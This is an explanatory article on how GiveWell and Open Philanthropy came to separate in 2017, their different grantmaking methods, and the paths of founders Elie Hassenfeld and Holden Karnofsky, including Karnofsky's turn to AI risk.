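# Elie Hassenfeld on why GiveWell and Open Philanthropy separated and what each one does

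## How GiveWell came to run two kinds of giving, 2007 to 2014

GiveWell is an American nonprofit that studies charitable programs, mostly in global health, and recommends those it estimates will save or improve the most lives per dollar. Elie Hassenfeld and Holden Karnofsky founded it in 2007. By November 2026 GiveWell counted more than 160,000 donors, who had given over $3.5 billion to the organizations it recommends.

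In 2011 GiveWell opened GiveWell Labs, a research arm that could look at any cause. It took the name Open Philanthropy Project in 2014, became a separate organization in June 2017, and has been called Coefficient Giving since late 2025. Karnofsky left with it and turned to AI risk, the possibility that advanced AI systems cause a global catastrophe. Hassenfeld stayed and still runs GiveWell.

### The charity club

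In 2006 Hassenfeld and Karnofsky worked at a hedge fund in Connecticut and had money to give away. They and several colleagues formed a "charity club" in which each member picked a cause and researched the best charities working on it, according to NextBillion's *That Time a Hedge Funder Quit His Job* (2015), a profile of Hassenfeld. Hassenfeld chose water in Africa and was soon staying up until three in the morning on Fridays reading academic papers about diarrhea. GiveWell's *Our Story* (2018) says the group was eight friends and that private foundations refused when the group asked them to share what they had learned. GiveWell has believed ever since that information about how to help people should never be secret.

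Neither founder had any training in the field. In a jokey blog post that dropped the founders' pseudonyms, *The veil of secrecy is lifted. Ladies, the race is on*, Karnofsky (2007) wrote that he had a bachelor's degree from Harvard, Hassenfeld had one from Columbia, and each had spent three years at a hedge fund. Hassenfeld's degree is in religion, according to GiveWell's *Our People*. Both men were 26 at the end of 2007 and had given up six-figure incomes, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Former Hedge-Fund Analysts Turn Attention to Charities* (2007). Former coworkers provided $300,000 in startup funding.

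They offered a service for donors much like themselves, who had some money but no staff and no way to check a charity's account of its own success. GiveWell asked charities in a field, such as disaster relief or HIV prevention, a long list of questions, then published its verdict with the reasons. GiveWell also thought small donors mattered because individuals account for the vast majority of American giving. If even a small portion of them followed the evidence, aid charities would have a reason to produce it.

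GiveWell's early donors were unusual. In *Q&A with Elie Hassenfeld* (2020), an interview with Nathan Labenz, Hassenfeld recalled that donors from 2009 to 2011 would argue by phone about whether the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that distributes mosquito nets, monitored its work well enough to deserve GiveWell's recommendation. He also said that he and Karnofsky knew nothing about charity or international development when they started, so they chose programs where data was easiest to find and results were fairly quick and fairly easy to count. By his account, they first favored measurable programs because they were inexperienced, which makes it less surprising that they were willing to relax that preference four years later.

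### What measurement buys

Evidence-backed giving means funding programs whose effects researchers have measured, often in randomized trials, and whose cost per result can be estimated. GiveWell (2024) worked through an example of what $3,000 does when it pays for preventive malaria medicine in Nigeria.

A monthly course of the medicine costs about $1.37 to deliver, so $3,000 buys 2,189 courses. Children need 4.4 courses on average to get through the malaria season, so the money covers 498 children. Without the medicine, GiveWell would expect 4.1 malaria deaths a year among those children and the older children around them, who also benefit when transmission falls. About 70% of those deaths, or 2.9, would come in the season when the medicine protects. Trials suggest that it prevents 46% of these, or 1.3 deaths. GiveWell then lowers the estimate to one life saved, because its funding leads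 other funders to shift some of their money elsewhere.

Some of these figures, such as the price of a course, are solid. The 70% is a rough estimate, and the deduction for other funders, which alone removes almost a quarter of the benefit, is a judgment. Still, a sceptic can see each number and dispute it separately, as the donors on the phone did.

### Two constraints

By 2011 the founders thought their method excluded too much. *Announcing GiveWell Labs* (September 2011) described two constraints on GiveWell's research. GiveWell had chosen its areas of focus in advance, guessing where it would find the best charities, and it disqualified charities outside those areas. It also had to recommend charities without knowing how much money its recommendations would bring them.

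GiveWell did not know whether a charity on its list would receive $1,000 or $1 million, so it could safely recommend only charities that could use any amount. A distributor of nets could, since there was nearly always another district without them. A group with one good project and a fixed budget might receive too little to start the project or more than it could use. GiveWell had come across groups that might have been outstanding if someone had picked out a single project and paid for all of it, but it could not send individual donors to them.

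GiveWell Labs was to work under neither constraint. It would consider any opportunity in any sector, and donors had committed at least $1 million to it before anyone knew what the money would fund. When a reader asked about for-profit ventures, Karnofsky replied that Labs would not necessarily restrict itself to nonprofits, though he guessed the best opportunities lay there. GiveWell assigned about 25% of its research time to Labs and the other 75% to its existing search for international aid charities. It thought the distinction between the two might dissolve in time, but the distinction grew sharper instead.

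A follow-up post, *Why GiveWell Labs?* (2011), set out two goals. The first was to find better giving opportunities by going back to groups GiveWell had passed over and taking up ideas outside its chosen causes. The second was to become able to advise seven-figure donors.

GiveWell had reason to court large donors because they gave most of the money. It had more small donors than large ones, but far fewer than a hundred times as many, and one person giving $10,000 gives as much as a hundred people giving $100 each. GiveWell described itself as a niche product that few people cared about, but said those few cared a great deal and gave accordingly. It might therefore have the most influence among the richest of them. But its list suited people giving less than $1 million a year. People with more to give tended to want to fund whole projects, and GiveWell had none to suggest.

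### Choosing the problem first

A donor open to any cause has to choose which problem to work on before choosing whom to fund. That first choice is called cause selection, and the usual criteria are importance (how much harm the problem does), neglectedness (how little others are doing about it) and tractability (how much progress additional money would bring).

In 2011, GiveWell argued for taking this choice seriously mainly because the sector might determine a gift's effect more than anything else about it. A newcomer cannot know which sector is best, and it looked "very dangerous" to guess and then stick with the guess. The ranking of sectors also changes over time. Medical research for poor countries may have been a great area for a donor before the Gates Foundation arrived, and a much worse one after the foundation had tried to fund the best of it. This was in effect an argument from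 neglectedness, though GiveWell did not use that term.

GiveWell acknowledged that a generalist funder would find it hard to compare a vaccine project with a law reform on consistent principles, and could easily slide into giving on a whim. A generalist would also lack a specialist's knowledge of past failures in a field and of the people working in it. To compensate, GiveWell planned to look for people who had ideas and lacked only money, and to ask other funders and experts for their opinions before recommending anything. It also expected to specialize gradually in whichever sectors looked promising. This approach is reasonable, though it depends heavily on the generalist's ability to tell which experts to believe.

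### The price of a long shot

Many of the opportunities that Labs could now consider had not been tested in a trial and never would be. Researchers cannot, for example, randomize a change in national policy across hundreds of countries. One way to fund such work is hits-based giving, which means backing many risky projects in the expectation that most will fail and a few will succeed greatly. GiveWell did not describe Labs this way in 2011. It said only that the work was a bit experimental, and Karnofsky's essay on hits-based giving came later. But a funder that stops requiring measured results needs another way to justify its spending, and Open Philanthropy came to use hits-based giving.

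GiveWell's *Our Top Charities*, last updated in September 2025, lists average costs of $3,500 to $5,500 per life saved across four programs, including $4,000 for seasonal malaria medicine. At $4,000 per life, a gift of $1 million saves 250 lives. Suppose another funder splits $1 million into ten risky grants of $100,000, and nine achieve nothing. To match the malaria gift, the tenth must save 250 lives, whereas $100,000 of malaria medicine would save 25.

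The target changes with the cost per life, to about 286 lives at $3,500 and 182 at $5,500, but the multiple stays the same. If one bet in ten succeeds, the winning bet has to do ten times as much good as the same sum spent on the proven program. If one in twenty succeeds, it has to do twenty times as much. The argument therefore depends on the odds of success and how much good a success would do, and for a project without precedent both are guesses. Ten independent bets with a one-in-ten chance each will all fail about 35% of the time, so a funder looking back on ten failures cannot easily tell bad luck from bad judgment.

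Even for the safer kind of giving, GiveWell (2021), in a guide revised in November 2025, calls its cost-per-life estimates "often highly uncertain" and rounds them up to the nearest $500 to avoid suggesting too much precision. Two March 2024 grants for the same malaria program had estimated costs of around $3,500 per life saved in Borno, Nigeria, and $6,500 in Togo. Estimates for newer and much larger grants are similar. *Announcing Our Largest Grant to Date* (2026) describes a $276 million grant for nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which GiveWell expected to avert roughly 67,000 deaths at about $4,100 each. An error of a factor of two is serious, but a guess about a one-off campaign can be wrong by far more.

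Hassenfeld said in *Q&A with Elie Hassenfeld* that "a big part" of the work that became Open Philanthropy was a project to understand what had worked in the history of philanthropy. He was speaking nine years after Labs began and three years after it separated from GiveWell. He saw the project as a continuation of GiveWell's practice of judging every charity on its track record. When results take too long to measure, he thought, a funder has to rely heavily on the best case that history supports.

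### A foundation as partner

GiveWell already knew a donor who could give seven figures. Cari Tuna, a former *Wall Street Journal* reporter, had created a foundation, Good Ventures, in 2011 with Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and the couple planned to give away most of their wealth within their lifetimes. Tuna wrote in *Guest post from Cari Tuna* (December 2011) that she had read about GiveWell in a book by the philosopher Peter Singer and had met Karnofsky through a mutual friend. She joined GiveWell's board in April 2011, five months before it announced GiveWell Labs. GiveWell did not name the donors behind the first $1 million for Labs, and the gifts Tuna announced that December followed its existing list of recommended charities, so it is unclear whether GiveWell designed Labs for her. She gave $500,000 to GiveWell's first choice that season, the Against Malaria Foundation,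 and $250,000 to its second, the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative.

The relationship soon went well beyond that of donor and adviser. In June 2012, Karnofsky announced in a GiveWell blog post, *GiveWell and Good Ventures*, that the two organizations would "act as a single team" wherever their interests overlapped. They would keep one list of priorities and divide the work to avoid duplication. If someone brought Tuna a proposal in an area that GiveWell was handling, she would pass it to GiveWell instead of evaluating it herself. They were trying out joint screening of new staff, and GiveWell planned to move to the San Francisco Bay Area, partly to be near Good Ventures. The two remained separate legal entities, each with full authority over its own money.

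Karnofsky thought the arrangement was unusual. He suggested that it might be a bad idea whose problems would show up later, or that nonprofits might copy businesses too closely and fail to see that organizations with a shared mission and no profits to divide can work together without merging. He leaned toward the second explanation. One reader objected that a rule against doing any work twice removes the chance to catch mistakes. Karnofsky replied that a single organization can set up its own teams to check each other, and that GiveWell would do more of this if it had the capacity.

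The partnership with Good Ventures changed GiveWell's audience. GiveWell's public list had to persuade thousands of strangers, so it needed charities that could use any amount they received and evidence that a stranger could follow. Good Ventures could fund a whole project with a single decision. Its president sat on GiveWell's board and could ask about a grant directly. She could also risk being wrong about one, which someone giving $1,000 a year might not want to do. GiveWell kept serving small donors with its list of top charities, but its research for Labs was now for a funder with different needs and far more money.

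### A new name

On August 20, 2014, GiveWell Labs became the Open Philanthropy Project. Karnofsky (2014), in *Open Philanthropy Project (formerly GiveWell Labs)*, explained that "open" meant open to many possible causes and open about the work. He wrote that the name changed partly because GiveWell and Good Ventures ran the project as partners and wanted a name that did not belong to either. They also wanted to begin separating the brands, because the project was turning into "something extremely different" from GiveWell's search for evidence-backed charities serving the global poor. Karnofsky called this a step toward possibly housing the two under separate organizations, which had not yet happened.

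Karnofsky was franker about the difference when he answered a comment on the GiveWell (2014) blog announcement. A reader worried that people would assume the new project met GiveWell's standards of proof. Karnofsky replied that people should not assume its positions had the same kind of support, but should know that the staff were capable of GiveWell-style analysis and had deliberately chosen not to aim for it where it was missing.

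Good Ventures' *Introducing the Open Philanthropy Project* gave the same two reasons, but attributed the wish to separate the brands to GiveWell alone. It presented the new name as a better way to communicate about the work, with no change in the process. In August 2014 the Open Philanthropy Project was a name, a logo and a website. It had no employees of its own, and the people who worked on it were formally part of GiveWell or Good Ventures.

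## The legal separation of June 2017 and the reasons given

### Two staffs in one organization

Open Philanthropy stayed inside GiveWell for almost three years after taking its new name, during which it became the more expensive part of the organization. GiveWell had five employees when it moved from New York to San Francisco at the start of 2013. Hassenfeld told donors at an event in San Francisco that it had 23 or 24 by June 2015, and that the new staff would support both kinds of research (transcript in GiveWell, 2015).

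GiveWell usually spent half of each of these events on its charities and half on Open Philanthropy. Hassenfeld spoke first that day. He introduced Karnofsky's half as the "more open-ended, less focused on evidence" part of the work, then spent his own hour on mosquito nets, cash transfers and deworming pills. He did not mention a split. He said GiveWell's top charities were the groups he was most confident in, but were still "far from a sure thing."

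A year later the founders were openly planning to separate. *June 2016 GiveWell board meeting* (2016), an outside listener's rough transcript of a recording GiveWell posted, conveys the gist of what people said but not always their exact words. Hassenfeld told the board that 15 people worked on Open Philanthropy, 15 on GiveWell and eight on operations for both. Open Philanthropy accounted for about two thirds of expenses. He said these were estimates because the organizations had not yet separated. One board member complained that the budget presentation did not allow meaningful oversight and that he did not feel he was doing his job. Hassenfeld agreed with the criticism.

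Hassenfeld came closest to giving his own view of the split in another exchange at that meeting. A board member worried that GiveWell would lose momentum once the part that had absorbed the most effort was gone. Hassenfeld answered that most of the big donors knew GiveWell and loved it for what it was, and that they neither knew nor cared that Open Philanthropy existed. He added that keeping GiveWell going might take only one full-time employee, which he would consider a great outcome. Karnofsky said he would be content if GiveWell found a new charity only once every ten years.

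Hassenfeld was arguing that the split would do GiveWell little harm, which is not a reason to split. GiveWell as an institution took the same position. In a board agenda for November 2016, GiveWell (2016) predicted that the split would "not meaningfully affect" its funding, and listed "explaining the split to the public" as a topic to discuss.

### The sale

GiveWell planned to move Open Philanthropy's staff to a new entity by the end of 2016. In its review of the year, GiveWell (2017) acknowledged that it missed that target, though it was by then "effectively operating as two separate teams." It spent about $5.5 million on operations in 2016, including $3.5 million on Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky told donors in New York on May 22, 2017, that the delay was due to the complexity of the spin-off, according to a transcript also published by GiveWell (2017).

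The board members without a conflict of interest had unanimously approved the main terms on April 25. The sale closed on May 31 and took effect on June 1. Five days later Karnofsky told donors in San Francisco that "nothing really changes overnight," according to the transcript from GiveWell (2017), and asked them not to tweet the news before the public announcement.

A new company, Open Philanthropy Project LLC, paid GiveWell $2.65 million for assets related mainly to Open Philanthropy, including intellectual property. GiveWell had spent roughly the same amount on the project in nine months of 2016. GiveWell has a policy of giving unrestricted money beyond its needs to the charities it recommends. When a reader asked whether it had done so with the proceeds, GiveWell replied that it had not yet. In October 2017 its board concluded that GiveWell had no excess to pass on.

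Fifteen employees, including Karnofsky, left GiveWell for the LLC. Karnofsky stepped down as co-executive director, and Hassenfeld became the sole executive director. Hassenfeld remained a full-time GiveWell employee but planned to keep spending 10 to 20% of his time on Open Philanthropy, as he had for several years. In a strategy review that August, he put the figure for the first half of 2017 at 12% (GiveWell, 2017).

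About nine other GiveWell employees also kept doing some work for the LLC. GiveWell had counted 35 staff that spring, so around 20 remained after the transfer, and Hassenfeld and these nine made up about half of them. They were to record their hours for the LLC so that GiveWell could charge for them. The two organizations also kept sharing an office, under a lease that ran until March 2019, and the LLC planned to donate the space GiveWell used.

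### Two announcements

GiveWell announced the separation in a blog post credited to Catherine Hollander, its only full-time outreach employee, rather than to Hassenfeld. It said the separation would help preserve its mission and clarify its brand as a source of evidence-backed, cost-effective charities, but did not explain what had threatened the mission. GiveWell used most of the post to reassure donors that its list of top charities would continue as before, and called the separation "a formal reflection" of how it and Open Philanthropy had already been operating.

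In *The Open Philanthropy Project Is Now an Independent Organization*, Karnofsky (2017) wrote that if the two groups had first met in 2017, they would not have decided to merge. They used very different criteria, with GiveWell starting from evidence and Open Philanthropy from the choice of a cause. Some people associated Open Philanthropy with GiveWell and so misunderstood what it would fund and what it required of grantees. Open Philanthropy also did "significantly more debatable work," and Karnofsky did not want that work to damage GiveWell's reputation for being thorough and relatively uncontroversial. Separate finances would let people support either one without the other. He also thought Open Philanthropy could do more good as an LLC.

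Hassenfeld's talk in New York shows how different the two organizations had become. He said GiveWell's donors had little time to think about a gift, while Open Philanthropy's had a lifetime to think about their giving and could hire their own staff. GiveWell's website had everything a donor needed to understand its recommendations, but no single person at Open Philanthropy could explain every grant it made.

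Open Philanthropy deliberately allowed some grants that its leaders were not convinced by. It hired a specialist, called a program officer, to lead its grantmaking in each field. Karnofsky and Tuna had to feel convinced by about half of a program officer's grants. For another 40%, they only had to see how they might agree if they knew more. The last 10% could go to grants that made no sense to them, as long as they saw no major risk of harm. GiveWell could not have chosen its recommended charities this way without giving up its promise to publish the full case for each one.

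Karnofsky attributed the split to differences in donors and methods. Neither he nor GiveWell mentioned AI when announcing the separation. He discussed AI risk at both donor events that spring, but as one of several causes, alongside pandemics, criminal justice and farm animal welfare.

### What an LLC permits

A limited liability company, or LLC, is an ordinary American business form whose owners are not normally responsible for its debts. GiveWell is a charity under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code. Donors to such a charity can deduct their gifts from their taxable income, but the law restricts the charity's lobbying and bars it from supporting candidates for office. An LLC has neither the tax benefit nor those restrictions.

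Karnofsky wanted staff to be free to consider whatever seemed most cost-effective, whether or not the recipient was a charity. As examples, he cited two recommendations Open Philanthropy had already made, an investment in the plant-based meat company Impossible Foods and a contribution to Greater Greater Washington for housing advocacy through a 501(c)(4). This type of nonprofit can lobby more freely, but its donors get no tax deduction. He added that Open Philanthropy might later recommend support for district attorney candidates who favored criminal justice reform.

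The alternative Karnofsky discussed was a private foundation, a charity that usually gets its money from one family or company. Funders could then have deducted what they gave toward Open Philanthropy's running costs, but the rules would have limited the time its staff could spend on some opportunities outside the charitable sector. He judged the freedom to pursue those opportunities to be worth more than the deduction.

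That freedom cost fairly little in lost tax deductions. The LLC would employ the staff and recommend grants, but Good Ventures or a donor-advised fund (an account at a charity from which a donor suggests grants) would generally fund the grants. Money for grants to charities therefore stayed deductible, while money for running costs didn't. In 2016 those costs were $3.5 million, and Open Philanthropy recommended more than $100 million in grants.

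Outsiders also lost a source of information, because the LLC would no longer file the public tax forms that nonprofits file. Karnofsky promised to keep publishing notes, grant write-ups and the reasoning behind major decisions, but doing so was now voluntary. The listener who transcribed the 2016 board meeting had expected the split to make GiveWell's staff and budget easier to follow, but feared that comparable information about Open Philanthropy might become impossible to get.

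### Which reasons needed a new organization

GiveWell and Open Philanthropy did not need to be separate legal entities to use different criteria. Many nonprofits run programs that have little in common, and by early 2017 Open Philanthropy had its own leader, staff, website and methods while still legally part of GiveWell. GiveWell described the separation as a formality, which suggests that the existing arrangement already allowed for their practical differences.

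The confusion among grantees was a branding problem that GiveWell and Good Ventures had tried to solve with the new name in 2014. Karnofsky's complaint suggests that the name was not enough. It was probably hard to convince applicants that GiveWell's standards did not apply when the person they were dealing with worked for GiveWell. Legal independence did not fully separate the brands either. GiveWell's list of past events includes two in December 2017 and two in 2018 where donors heard about both its charity recommendations and Open Philanthropy's progress.

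The argument about reputation is stronger. While Open Philanthropy was part of GiveWell, GiveWell had to answer for every recommendation Open Philanthropy's staff made, including any that GiveWell's donors would have found strange or objectionable. After the separation, GiveWell could truthfully say that such recommendations came from another organization. This protected its reputation only partly, because Karnofsky and Tuna, who approved Open Philanthropy's grants, stayed on GiveWell's board.

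Separating the finances solved a problem that neither announcement described. A Good Ventures grant for Open Philanthropy's expenses ran out at the end of September 2016, and GiveWell covered them from then until the separation. According to GiveWell's *Revenue projections and current assets* (2017), a paper for the June board meeting, GiveWell expected to ask Good Ventures for $2 million to $3 million to cover these expenses. Good Ventures had not committed to pay, although GiveWell believed it would. The sum was large for GiveWell, which had about $5.3 million in unrestricted funds at the end of April. Better bookkeeping and an earlier grant could have fixed the problem within one organization, but a separate company with its own accounts removed it altogether.

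Only the argument for an LLC strictly required a new entity, and it was narrower than it first appears, because Open Philanthropy had recommended both the Impossible Foods investment and the housing advocacy while it was still part of GiveWell. The clearest new freedom was political giving, which Karnofsky mentioned only as a possibility. He also wrote that the founders had decided to explore a spin-off more than a year earlier and then spent a long time choosing a structure. The LLC argument therefore explains the new organization's legal form better than it explains the decision to separate. The other arguments together make a more convincing case for leaving. GiveWell's board was responsible for a project that used most of GiveWell's operating budget, served one main funder and followed standards that GiveWell did not apply to its own list.

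### People on both sides

When a charity sells property to a company run by its own insiders, the usual danger is that the price will be too low. Three of GiveWell's directors were on both sides of the sale. GiveWell expected Tuna to manage and fund the LLC, Karnofsky to manage it and work for it, and Hassenfeld to manage it and consult for it. All three sat on the LLC's five-member Board of Managers, its equivalent of a board of directors. The other two members were Moskovitz and Alexander Berger, who had moved from GiveWell's charity research to Open Philanthropy.

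GiveWell excluded all three from the discussions and votes on the sale. A subcommittee of four other directors, Tim Ogden, Rob Reich, Jake Gibson and Phil Steinmeyer, negotiated the main terms and recommended them to the board. GiveWell also hired outside lawyers and a valuation firm to estimate a fair market price. As part of the separation, the LLC pledged to give any profits from its first three years to GiveWell's top charities, which offered some protection if the assets turned out to be worth more than the buyer had paid.

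These safeguards were serious but had one weakness. The board appointed Ogden and Sarah Ward to negotiate the final agreements. Ward, GiveWell's director of operations, reported to Hassenfeld, and GiveWell had planned for her to run operations at both organizations temporarily after the split. However, she had limited discretion because the final agreements had to follow the terms the subcommittee had already negotiated.

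The buyers also had little reason to push for a low price. Good Ventures had paid most of Open Philanthropy's operating expenses from the beginning and was a major supporter of GiveWell. Tuna and Moskovitz probably supplied the $2.65 million. If so, they were buying something they had largely paid to create, and the money went to a charity they wanted to succeed.

Outsiders can check the process of the separation more easily than its terms. GiveWell removed 55 minutes of audio about the separation from its recording of the March 27 board meeting, according to GiveWell's *Clear Fund Board Meeting* (2017), whose title uses GiveWell's legal name. GiveWell did not record the April 25 meeting. It cited confidentiality obligations in both cases and published detailed minutes instead, but redacted the list of agreed terms from the April minutes.

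By June 6 Gibson and Steinmeyer, half of the subcommittee, had resigned from the board. According to GiveWell's *Minutes for the June 6, 2017 Meeting of The Clear Fund* (2017), Hassenfeld said they had left mainly to reduce the board to a more manageable size. Nothing in the minutes connects their departure to the sale. That summer, board members' annual disclosures identified earlier Open Philanthropy transactions that raised actual or apparent conflicts of interest. The board discussed them in October, but the outcome is redacted in GiveWell's *Minutes for the October 30, 2017 Meeting of The Clear Fund* (2017).

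## Karnofsky's turn to AI risk and Hassenfeld's reasons for staying with global health

### A critic changes his mind

Karnofsky recalled in The New York Times' *Ezra Klein Interviews Holden Karnofsky* that when he first had money to give, he wanted a website that would find him the best deal, like a Wirecutter (a product-review site) for charities. His best-known early writing on AI risk was a harsh charity review, "Thoughts on the Singularity Institute," which he posted on the forum LessWrong in May 2012. In it, he explained why he would not recommend the institute, a small nonprofit that worked on the dangers of superhuman AI and is now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

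Karnofsky thought that an AI whose designers believed they had given it a safe goal would still be extremely dangerous, because a small mistake in the goal could be disastrous. He suggested that designers might avoid this problem by building tools instead of agents that act on their own. A tool would work out an answer and display it, as a mapping program displays a route. He also thought the scenario the institute feared required many specific assumptions to hold at once. One of his complaints about the institute itself was that it avoided feedback loops, situations where results would show whether its people were right.

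By September 2016 he had reversed much of this. "Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About," a post on Open Philanthropy's blog, covers AI risk, the promise of the effective altruism community (people who try to work out how to do the most good), and how much weight to put on metrics and feedback loops. He had once guessed that AI researchers had strong reasons for being unconcerned and had not bothered to publish them. After getting to know the field and watching how it received *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book about the danger, he concluded that most of the people best qualified to object had given the matter little thought. The lack of a good rebuttal suggests that the problem was neglected, which matters a lot in choosing causes, though it does not show that the danger is real.

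In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended $30 million over three years for OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory, and Karnofsky joined its board. He and his staff were still GiveWell employees. At $5,000 per life, a round figure Hassenfeld has often used, $30 million would save about 6,000 people. A grant that lowered the chance of a catastrophe killing all eight billion people by one in a million would save 8,000 in expectation. The case for such a grant can therefore rest on a change in probability too small for anyone to measure, before or after the grant.

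Karnofsky left Open Philanthropy in April 2024 for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, and joined the AI company Anthropic in 2025. In *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023), he had discussed a four-part plan for reducing AI risk: research on making AI systems safe, standards and monitoring, information security, and a successful but careful AI company. His move to Anthropic fits the last part. In July 2025, according to 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he argued that a leading AI company could develop cheap safety measures for others to adopt, try out policies that regulators might later require, and gather data on what advanced AI can do. He worked for such a company by then, so he had an interest in the conclusion, though he had held a version of it before he joined.

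### Where a donation makes the difference

When Hassenfeld explains his work, he starts with what a dollar can buy. In *(Approximately) Optimal Philanthropy*, a 2025 interview with Rational Reminder, he recalled that GiveWell spent its first couple of years comparing programs overseas with programs in New York City, where he then lived. A place in a New York charter school cost $1,000 to $2,000 a year, while a few thousand dollars could prevent the death of a young child overseas. GiveWell moved its work abroad because of that gap.

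Hassenfeld does not claim that global health is the world's most important problem. At a New York donor event in December 2023, he said GiveWell was looking for places where donations would change the most, rather than trying to select the most important problems or the people it would most like to help, according to GiveWell's transcript (2023). He called these places "a very small range of all the issues that matter in the world." Open Philanthropy also considers what money can achieve when it chooses causes, but it gives the size of the problem much more weight.

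Hassenfeld also said at a December 2021 donor event that GiveWell always asked why it should be the one to pay for a possible grant (transcript in GiveWell 2021). He left basic scientific research to others for the time being, because many funders already concentrated on it and GiveWell, an organization of generalists, could not judge the ideas well. In Clearer Thinking's *Why it's so hard to have confidence that charities are doing good* (2022), an interview with Spencer Greenberg, he gave a similar reason for leaving out animal welfare. He disavowed things he had written when he was younger about not taking animals seriously, and said he now did. But he thought GiveWell could add little to the work of Open Philanthropy's farm animal team and Animal Charity Evaluators, which does for animal charities roughly what GiveWell does for global health.

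In *Q&A with Elie Hassenfeld*, he applied this reasoning to effective altruism as a whole. He called humanity's long-term future, animal welfare and building the movement "exceptionally valuable" causes. He was happy that others worked on them, because this let GiveWell focus on the area where its position, culture and comparative advantage allowed it to do the most.

GiveWell's expertise is a better reason for GiveWell to stay in global health than for Hassenfeld himself to stay. GiveWell is good at judging malaria programs largely because he and his staff have spent years doing it, and Karnofsky gave up the same advantage when he turned to AI risk. But Hassenfeld seems to trust the organization Karnofsky built. When Greenberg asked where he would give if he couldn't use GiveWell's recommendations, he said, "I'll just give to Open Phil," and then admitted he did not know whether it took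 donations.

The case for staying with global health has probably become stronger by Hassenfeld's own test, because each remaining dollar can usually do more when other funders leave a field. In GiveWell's December webinar *Growing Needs Shrinking Aid* (2025), he said major cuts to global health aid that year had reduced access to needed services for millions of people.

### Learning from results

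Karnofsky came to put less weight on feedback loops, while Hassenfeld still puts a great deal on them. At the GiveWell event in 2023, Hassenfeld said there was a huge amount GiveWell did not know about helping people 10,000 miles away, so it preferred grants where it would find out fairly soon whether it had made a good decision. He allowed exceptions and called the preference "clearly a weakness" compared with an ideal GiveWell that could measure everything, but he did not feel confident that GiveWell would choose well without such feedback.

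His favorite example is No Lean Season, a program that offered people in rural Bangladesh a small payment or loan to travel to cities for work in the hungry months before the harvest. Several randomized trials had found large effects on migration and income. GiveWell helped start the program, put it on its list of top charities and paid for another trial at a larger scale. He recalls that the earlier studies had reached perhaps 1,000 or 2,000 people at a time. The program now had to reach around 100,000. The new trial found no net increase in migration, and the program shut down.

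Feedback has also led GiveWell to give more. In 2026 GiveWell reported on its 2021 grant to Fortify Health, which adds iron to food in India. An evaluation found the program roughly twice as cost-effective as projected, and GiveWell renewed its support with $10 million.

Greenberg challenged this preference with the standard case for hits-based giving, and asked why GiveWell did not spread its money widely, as venture capitalists do. Hassenfeld replied that investors can see which company became Google because it is worth a fortune, but a funder needs an evaluation to tell which charity succeeded, and so which one to keep funding. Greenberg was not fully persuaded. He said some investors put money only into a company's first round and still do well by spreading it widely.

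Both have a point. Suppose a funder gives $1 million to each of 100 projects, of which 99 do one unit of good and one does 1,000. The total is 1,099 units, about eleven times what 100 ordinary projects would achieve, so spreading the money works well even if nobody identifies the best project. But a funder who can identify it might get as much as 100,000 units by giving it the next $100 million, if the project can absorb the money, instead of about 1,099 by spreading the money again. Identifying the best project is extremely hard in work on AI risk, because if no catastrophe happens, it may be impossible to tell which grant helped to prevent it. Hassenfeld did not make that connection himself.

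### Longtermism and AI in his own words

Hassenfeld gave no view on AI risk in the 2020 interview or at the donor events of December 2022 and December 2023. The closest he came in 2020 was saying that he enjoyed doing his day job at GiveWell and then listening to the philosopher Toby Ord discuss his new book, *The Precipice*, on a podcast. *The Precipice* ranks AI among the greatest threats to humanity's survival. Hassenfeld praised the intellectual energy in the community but did not say whether he agreed with Ord.

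Before the 2020 interview, Gertler collected readers' questions for Hassenfeld in *AMA*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. One reader asked what he would say to donors who wondered whether their money would be better spent on the long term. Another asked what he did well that Karnofsky did not, and vice versa. The interviewer asked him neither question.

At the December 2022 event, according to GiveWell's transcript (2022), the journalist Kelsey Piper said technological forecasting was hard but a lot might plausibly change, and asked whether GiveWell thought about the world ten years out. Hassenfeld said it tended not to. GiveWell did not ignore the future, he said, but one of its core beliefs was something like "we don't really know," and it wanted evidence to drive its decisions. He hoped this came from humility. For malaria, he was thinking about the next several years, since people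 replace their nets every two or three years.

Longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily in present choices, came up that evening in connection with donations from FTX. The cryptocurrency exchange, whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was a prominent backer of effective altruism, had collapsed the month before. Hassenfeld said FTX had given $1.5 million to GiveWell's top charities, less than 1% of what GiveWell expected to raise that year, because it was more interested in longtermism than in GiveWell. In the Rational Reminder interview he said GiveWell had returned the money to the bankruptcy estate. He thought GiveWell had suffered less from the scandal because it had never fully identified itself with effective altruism, although it might still be losing donors, in ways it could not measure, because of the damage to the movement's reputation.

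### GiveWell moves into policy

GiveWell had begun to widen its scope beyond programs tested in trials, which made it harder to tell apart from Open Philanthropy. Hassenfeld said in *Q&A with Elie Hassenfeld* that it was moving into public health regulation by supporting laws on lead paint, tobacco and alcohol. Alcohol was the top priority because it causes a great deal of disease and few philanthropists work on it. He chose regulation as an easier way into work that is harder to measure, and hoped GiveWell would expand further. A shortage of senior researchers was slowing GiveWell down.

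By the end of 2023 GiveWell had supported groups working on lead regulation in poorer countries, but Hassenfeld told the GiveWell audience that it had largely failed to persuade rich countries to spend their aid more cost-effectively. A senior official at Britain's aid department had once asked for help in moving money toward malaria programs. GiveWell wrote a paper on the funding gaps, and the official took it to colleagues, who answered that the department did more innovative work than that. Open Philanthropy had since started its own program on the amount and quality of aid, and Hassenfeld was excited to see what it could do.

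GiveWell did better when it helped governments run health services. Penicillin cures syphilis, but Hassenfeld said about a million pregnant women worldwide have the disease, and each year some 300,000 children are stillborn, die very early or have a disability as a result. In Liberia, most pregnant women already visited clinics that tested them for HIV. A newer test could detect both diseases, but the country had not switched to it. GiveWell paid a nonprofit, Evidence Action, to help the government make the change. He put the total cost at around $10 million.

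To check the results, Evidence Action worked to add a column for syphilis to clinic records and tracked deliveries of penicillin. It also considered posting someone outside the examination room to ask each woman what care she had received, but decided with GiveWell that this would be too invasive. The clinic records and delivery data are weaker evidence than a trial, but Hassenfeld thought they were enough to tell whether the program was working.

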